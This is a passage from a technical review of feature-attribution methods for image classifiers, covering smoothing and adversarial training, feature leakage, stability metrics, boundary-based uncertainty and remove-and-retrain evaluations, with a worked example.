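Training with a large learning rate came close to matching the explicit penalty in accuracy and sensitivity, with about a quarter of the computation. For the ResNet-50, this meant raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5. The transformer became unstable when all its layers used the same large rate, so its final layer used one-tenth the rate of the others.

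The comparison favours the large learning rate in two ways. First, all the other methods used the low rate, which was evidently a poor choice for accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3 percent accuracy on ImageNette with a smaller standard network, though they did not stop training at a fixed loss as Mehrpanah and colleagues did. Anyone who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have most of this benefit. Second, adversarial training used an ε of only 0.0001 for the ResNet-50, at most about a fortieth of the ε Bhusal and colleagues used on ImageNette, so the result is little evidence about adversarial training at its usual strength.

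The methods ranked differently on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced saliency-map sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.18, and the large learning rate reduced it to 0.24. The explicit penalty increased it to 0.57, and SAM increased it to 0.45. The large learning rate also slightly increased the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients, from 0.11 to 0.14. Whether a method helps on a new dataset therefore has to be measured. The search took only 10 steps, so all these scores are lower bounds on the worst case.

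### Attributions read from attention

The attention layers of a vision transformer give each image patch a set of weights that determine how much that patch draws on the others. Many people read these weights as an attribution. Softmax makes each set add up to 1, so the weights can range from evenly spread to concentrated entirely on one patch.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, limits how far they can move. Two maps that each put all their weight on a different patch are 1.41 apart in Euclidean distance, while two nearly even maps can hardly differ. Large learning rates tend to concentrate attention, which leaves the weights more room to change. The limit doesn't predict how much a small input change will move them.

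On ImageNette, the large learning rate left the sensitivity of the final layer's attention at 0.14 but raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35. The explicit penalty raised rollout's sensitivity to 0.30. Both methods had made gradients more stable in the same type of network.

Replacing softmax with attention weights that need not add up to 1 allowed the large learning rate to reduce rollout sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17, which was still above the ordinary softmax network's 0.12. But sensitivity rose from 0.73 to 1.01 for an attribution that multiplies attention by gradients.

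Softmax does not always prevent the gains. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the final layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00. Average entropy was almost exactly at its maximum for every softmax network in that experiment, so entropy as measured there cannot explain the difference.

### Do the gradients mark the features that matter?

A stable map can still highlight the wrong features. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k percent and the other only the bottom k percent. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the bottom-pixel network from that of the top-pixel network. A positive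 difference means that the gradients ranked informative pixels higher.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below 40 percent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Simple fully connected networks gave a positive difference on photographs of house numbers but did no better than random rankings on FMNIST. Adversarially trained networks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and a larger ε increased them. The test shows which pixels are informative to a new network, and these may not be the pixels that the original network used.

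Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, an image dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

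When the digit was always in the top half, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only that half. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients also mark places where the digit appears in other images, and they call this feature leakage. They prove that it can occur in a simplified setting with very wide one-layer networks, where the gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the signal.

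A small example shows why adversarial training can stop the leakage. Suppose one of five features is +1 or −1, its sign gives the class, and the other four features are zero. The model F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 is always right, but its gradient is 1 for every feature. Changing each feature by 0.35 can shift F by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the predicted class. A model that moves each feature toward zero by up to 0.35 before adding them still predicts correctly after such changes. Its gradient is 1 for the feature with the signal and 0 for the rest.

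The leaking model in this example is linear, so it has no curvature and its saliency map is the same for every input. The robust model has kinks, so lower curvature cannot be what removes feature leakage. The leaking gradient describes the model correctly, because increasing any of the five features would raise the score, but it doesn't show which feature determined the prediction for this particular input.

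Later studies provide further evidence for the effect of adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues added a meaningless letter "A" to MNIST images and put noise on either the letter or the digit. A standard ResNet-18 tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) also notes that adversarial training reduces leakage, and uses BlockMNIST to evaluate a different smoothing penalty.

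Penalising the attributions directly has been less successful. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that one such penalty, based on Integrated Gradients, reduced leakage on BlockMNIST only slightly and notably lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning the network on 20 cleaned images reduced leakage further, and the paper's own method for correcting a trained network did better still.

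### When smoothing becomes underfitting

None of these methods distinguishes accidental bends in a model's boundary from bends that the true boundary also has. In the wavy example, where the true boundary is straight, halving the ripple's height halves both the peak curvature and the error. But if the true boundary is the parabola x2 = x1², a model boundary with half the parabola's curvature misclassifies at least 6.25 percent of inputs on the same square, which is half the error of the best horizontal line.

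The ResNet-50 whose activation was replaced with a smooth one after training had the best sensitivity in the comparison, 0.00, but its accuracy was 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes. Sensitivity scores should therefore always be reported with the same network's accuracy.

To find how much smoothing is harmful, one can train models at several smoothing strengths and measure their accuracy on unmodified training and held-out inputs. If both accuracies fall as the strength rises, the model is starting to underfit. If only training accuracy falls, the model may be fitting fewer wrong labels. The strongest setting before held-out accuracy drops is a reasonable limit, unless robustness to small changes is itself worth some loss of accuracy.

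### A different model, not a better explanation

Retraining produces a new model, whose gradients can't explain a decision the old model already made. Someone investigating why a deployed classifier rejected a loan application needs that classifier's gradients, however noisy.

The objection no longer applies if the new model replaces the old one, because the gradients then describe the model in use. Choosing a training method then becomes part of designing the system, and the resulting loss of accuracy affects everyone the system classifies, including those who never ask for an explanation.

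Substituting a smooth activation only when computing the map avoids retraining, but the substitute can be a much worse classifier. The ResNet-50 that fell to 10 percent accuracy used softplus with β = 1, about the value that Dombrowski and colleagues found gave clear maps on other networks. Anyone using a substitute should check that its predictions match the original model's, although two models that agree on nearly every input can still have very different gradients.

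## Testing an attribution before relying on it

Neither a robust model nor a boundary-based method guarantees that a particular attribution is reliable, so it makes sense to test the attribution itself. Four checks apply to a single input:

1. Repeat the attribution after small changes to the input.
2. Recompute it for other outputs and baselines.
3. Compare it with an attribution from the nearest boundary point.
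4. Remove or alter the highlighted features and measure how the output responds.

These checks compare the attribution with the model, so they cannot show that the model learned the right rule. In the parabola example, the model F = x2 − 0.25 does not use a feature that matters, yet its saliency map would pass all four checks.

### Stability under small input changes

Input-side stability compares the change in an attribution e with the change in the input. Output-side stability compares it with the change in the logits z. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, define relative versions of both:

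relative input stability = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

relative output stability = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε)

The outer maximum covers inputs x′ near x with the same predicted class. The divisions by e(x) and x are done feature by feature, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Lower values mean greater stability. As written, the input version fails when any feature of x is zero, such as a black pixel.

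Agarwal and colleagues argue that an attribution should change where the model's behaviour changes. A high output-side value is therefore more worrying than a high input-side one, because it shows that the attribution changed a lot while the model's scores barely changed.

Bhusal and colleagues measured input-side stability with the structural similarity index, which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps and equals 1 if they are identical. In their experiments, adversarial training raised this index but worsened output-side stability, so one measure cannot replace the other.

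A very stable attribution may contain little information. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) turns the squared gradients at each point of a path into weights that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weights are spread. At a very high temperature, every pixel gets the same score, so the map is stable but doesn't show which pixels matter.

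At the temperature Myana and colleagues chose, stability improved about 47-fold on average over the next-best method, while scores based on removing and restoring pixels improved by only 0.44 percent. Part of the stability gain may come from smaller attribution values. On a ResNet-101, the largest absolute change in the attribution map was 116 times smaller than the next-best method's, but the change relative to the map's length was only 12 times smaller. They warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

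### How the test radius changes the verdict

If the radius is large enough to cross the boundary, the test compares explanations of different predictions. In the linear example F = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5, the gradient of the predicted class's score difference is (3, 4) on one side and (−3, −4) on the other. The map appears to change by a vector of length 10, although the gradient of F is constant. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by discarding nearby inputs whose predicted class differs from the original input's. The share of discarded inputs is worth reporting because a high share means the radius is too large.

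A stability test with a very small radius can miss the kinks of a ReLU network. Suppose we replace the sine in the wavy example with a zigzag that has the same crests and troughs. Halfway between a crest and a trough, the nearest kink is 0.079 away. The attribution looks perfectly stable at any smaller radius, but a slightly larger radius includes points where the derivative with respect to x1 differs by 2.55.

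Random sampling can also miss the worst case inside a suitable radius. Myana and colleagues changed each image at random 50 times, moving each pixel value by up to 0.1. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 22 but typically moves the input only 0.06 along any one direction. The largest attribution change found in 50 draws is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case. They also tested directions chosen to be harmful, and their method kept its advantage.

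A radius can be a number of features instead of a distance. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) starts from the highlighted features and adds at most r others. Its stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. In one example, two methods highlighted mostly the same features but had very different stability rates at r = 2.

### Other outputs and baselines

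A feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability if it raises the other logits more. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) call such a feature a weak positive contributor in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. If two classes start level and a feature adds 1 to the first logit and 3 to the second, the probability of the first class falls from 0.50 to 0.12. The feature's attribution for the first class is then correctly positive for the logit and negative for the probability, so the reader has to choose which of the two to explain.

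An attribution of zero from a single baseline is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant, because changing the baseline can reveal an effect. Cai and colleagues give the example S = (x1 − x2)². With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the gradient is zero along the whole straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. With the baseline (1, 0) and the same input, it gives x2 an attribution of −1.

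### The nearest boundary and the data around it

Disagreement with an attribution from the nearest boundary point does not prove either one wrong, since they answer different questions.

The nearest boundary point may lie far from any real data. In June 2026, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied this problem for counterfactuals, which are small, meaningful changes that alter a prediction. They trained linear classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers that pretrained networks compute from images or text. For each embedding, they measured two quantities:

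- Boundary proximity is the distance to the plane where the two highest logits tie.
- Local data support is the distance to the 20th nearest example of the runner-up class. A smaller distance means stronger support.

They then moved each embedding in the direction that raised the runner-up's logit, limiting the distance and number of steps. On held-out examples, boundary proximity predicted whether the class changed and how far the embedding had to move much better than accuracy or loss did. Adding local support improved the predictions further across the datasets.

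On MNIST, two networks whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. Part of that gap may come from scale, because both networks had the same distance limit but their embeddings may differ in spread. Retraining only the linear classifier avoids this problem. With one language model's embeddings of film reviews, the success rate still varied by 33 points, while accuracy stayed the same to the nearest point. The boundary may not explain all of this variation, since doubling every logit doubles the length of each step without moving the boundary.

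These results concern embeddings, so they do not show which changes to an image or text are realistic. But they are a good reason to look for real examples of the other class near any boundary point used in an attribution. If there are none, the attribution may describe a change that real inputs never undergo.

### An uncertainty based on the boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) proposes GPEC, a method that estimates the uncertainty of an attribution. GPEC assumes that one input's attribution is less informative about another's when the decision boundary near them is complicated.

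GPEC measures complexity with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route between two boundary points that stays on the boundary. In the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), neighbouring crests are 0.314 apart in a straight line but 0.527 apart along the boundary. The method has five steps:

1. Sample points on the boundary. For neural networks, this means finding pairs of inputs on opposite sides and bisecting the line between them.
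2. Link nearby boundary points and estimate geodesic distances with a shortest-path algorithm.
3. Convert each distance d into a similarity, exp(−λd). With λ = 1, the two crests have a similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.73 if the boundary between them were straight.
4. For any two inputs, average these similarities over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to points near the inputs. A setting ρ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
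5. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from similar examples, to attributions at a set of reference inputs.

The uncertainty at x is the variance of the prediction:

V(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ k

Here k(x, x) is the similarity of x to itself, k contains the similarities between x and the reference inputs, K contains the similarities among the reference inputs, and N is the random error in their attributions.

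Hill and colleagues tested GPEC on a boundary that oscillates faster towards the centre of the input space, and its uncertainty estimates were highest near the centre. They also increased regularisation when training models, expecting this to simplify the boundaries and lower the uncertainty. Average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250 on a credit-risk dataset and from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 on CIFAR-10. Once GPEC had sampled the boundary, computing the uncertainty for 100 MNIST images took 13 seconds. Two methods that estimate uncertainty by repeatedly perturbing each input took more than 11 hours.

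These tests show that the uncertainty tends to rise with the model's complexity, but they don't show that it identifies wrong attributions. The formula for V doesn't contain the attribution values. Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients involve no random sampling, so N is zero for both, and GPEC gives them the same uncertainty at any given input. It also gives every feature the same uncertainty, so in the wavy example x2 would be as uncertain as x1, even though the derivative for x2 is always 1.

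Hill and colleagues also state that denting a flat piece of the boundary lowers the similarity between every pair of inputs, but their proof works only when ρ is small enough.

### Removing the highlighted features

Deletion and insertion curves test whether the highlighted features affect the output. Let p be the probability of the class under explanation and N the number of features. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the areas under the curves as

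deletion = (1/N) Σ_k p(x with its top k features replaced by a reference)

insertion = (1/N) Σ_k p(the reference with the top k features of x restored)

where k runs from 1 to N. The reference may be a black, average-coloured or blurred image. A good attribution should have low deletion and high insertion scores.

Both scores depend only on the order of the features, so with two features, the maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) get identical scores. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that optimise the two scores directly. A good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness for such a method, because the network may have learned which removals disrupt the model most.

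Removal also moves inputs away from the training data. A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels looks unlike the training images, so the model's confidence may fall because of the blacked-out pixels and not because of the missing information. ROAD addresses this by filling each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. Bhusal and colleagues used it to measure the average fall in the output as they removed the top-ranked pixels. For saliency maps on ImageNette, the fall was 0.13 for both the standard and the adversarially trained model, and 0.19 with feature-map smoothing.

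### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. It removes each image's highest-scoring features, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with features missing, low accuracy should mean that the removed features were informative. But many popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than choosing features at random.

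Cai and colleagues blame negative attributions. Suppose wheels are evidence for both cars and trucks, but stronger evidence for trucks. Wheels then get a positive score in pictures of trucks and a negative score in pictures of cars. Removing the highest-scoring parts of each picture erases wheels from the trucks but leaves them on the cars, so a new model trained on these pictures can learn to treat wheels as evidence for "car".

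The wavy example shows how large this leak can be. Suppose features are scored by the gradient of F for inputs in class 1 and of −F for those in class 2, and the higher-scoring feature is removed. If x2 remains, it reveals the class. If x1 remains, it also reveals the class, although it should be useless on its own. This happens because inputs of class 1 lose x2 only where cos(20 x1) is above −0.5, and inputs of class 2 lose it only where the cosine is below −0.5. A flexible new model could therefore reach nearly 100 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent after random removal. Ranking by absolute value removes the leak and gives 83 percent.

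Cai and colleagues propose several alternatives:

- KEAR keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest and retrains from scratch. High accuracy is now the good result.
- KAFT also keeps the highest-scoring features, but fine-tunes the original model instead of training a new one.
- KAFT-C retrains only the final classification layer. With 10 percent of the data and 10 percent of the training passes, it is 100 times as fast as KEAR.
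- |RAFT-C| removes the features with the largest absolute scores and retrains only the final layer. Low accuracy is the good result.

The first experiment removed 90 percent of the features from images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Under ROAR, saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than removing features at random. Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three on STL-10 but last on MNIST. Under KEAR and both KAFT variants, it ranked first on all three datasets.

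The next table gives the area between the KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| accuracy curves from 10 to 90 percent of features removed. A larger area is better, and a random ranking should score about zero. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path.

| Data and network | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | not tested |
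| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients did best on both ImageNet networks, scoring 30.07 on the ResNet-50 and 30.05 on the Swin-T. Ordinary Integrated Gradients was barely better than random on the Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that either too much of its path lies where the output is flat or opposing effects cancel along the path, as in (x1 − x2)².

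Integrated Gradients comes first in the new tests, as expected from theory, and this result has been counted in the tests' favour. That reasoning is partly circular, because the tests are supposed to find out which method is best. The tests also replace removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. If that baseline is black on MNIST, removing black pixels changes nothing, and Integrated Gradients already gives them a score of zero. Ranking pixels by brightness alone might also do well, but the MNIST comparison doesn't include that control.

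KEAR can also leak the class. In the wavy example, keeping the higher-scoring feature reveals the class just as removing it does, so accuracy is again nearly 100 percent, which KEAR counts as a success. An extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), suggests reading the two tests together and expecting higher accuracy from KEAR than from ROAR. Here both accuracies are close to 100 percent, so the saliency map correctly gets no credit.

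### A complete check

Suppose the wavy model puts the input (0.5, 0.3) in class 1, and an analyst wants to know which feature mainly keeps it there. The score difference F is 0.354 and the saliency map is (1.68, 1), so x1 ranks first. Before testing, the analyst decides to reject the map if x1 stops ranking first well before the input reaches the boundary, or if altering x1 cannot change the prediction.

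A search finds the nearest boundary point at (0.405, 0.097), an ℓ2 distance of 0.224. All the radii in the next table are smaller, so the predicted class is the same in every comparison.

| ℓ2 radius | Largest change in the saliency map | Does x1 always rank first? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1.69 | No |
| 0.13 | 3.68 | No, and its sign can reverse |

The ranking first changes at a radius of 0.024, about a tenth of the way to the boundary. Moving x1 from 0.5 to 0.55 reduces the derivative of F with respect to x1 from 1.68 to almost zero, while F rises by only 0.046. For this one change, the relative input stability is about 10 and the relative output stability, with F as the output, is about 22, so the map fails the first condition.

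Switching from F to the probability or log-probability does not change the gradient's ranking, because with two classes all three gradients point in the same direction. Integrated Gradients gives a different ranking. With baseline (0, 0), it attributes 0.05 to x1 and 0.30 to x2. For any other baseline with x2 = 0, x1 gets between −0.05 and 0.15, so x2 still ranks first. With baseline (0, 0), x2 also stays first after every input change of length up to 0.2.

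At the nearest boundary point, the gradient is (0.47, 1), which ranks x2 first. It is 34 degrees from the gradient at the input. The inputs fill the square evenly, so real examples of both classes lie nearby. With this boundary point as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.15 to x1 and 0.20 to x2.

For the removal test, the analyst uses (0, 0) as the reference and F in place of the probability. The deletion score, where lower is better, is 0.15 when x1 is removed first and 0.03 when x2 is removed first. The corresponding insertion scores, where higher is better, are 0.20 and 0.33, so both scores favour x2. The conclusive test is to vary each feature over its whole range. Changing x1 alone keeps F between 0.2 and 0.4, so the predicted class never changes, whereas lowering x2 below about −0.05 changes it.

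The analyst should reject the saliency map as an answer to this question because it correctly describes how the score responds to very small changes, but not what keeps the input in class 1. The analyst can use Integrated Gradients to identify x2 as the main feature, but the share it assigns to x1 depends on the baseline, rising from 15 percent with (0, 0) to 43 percent with the nearest boundary point.
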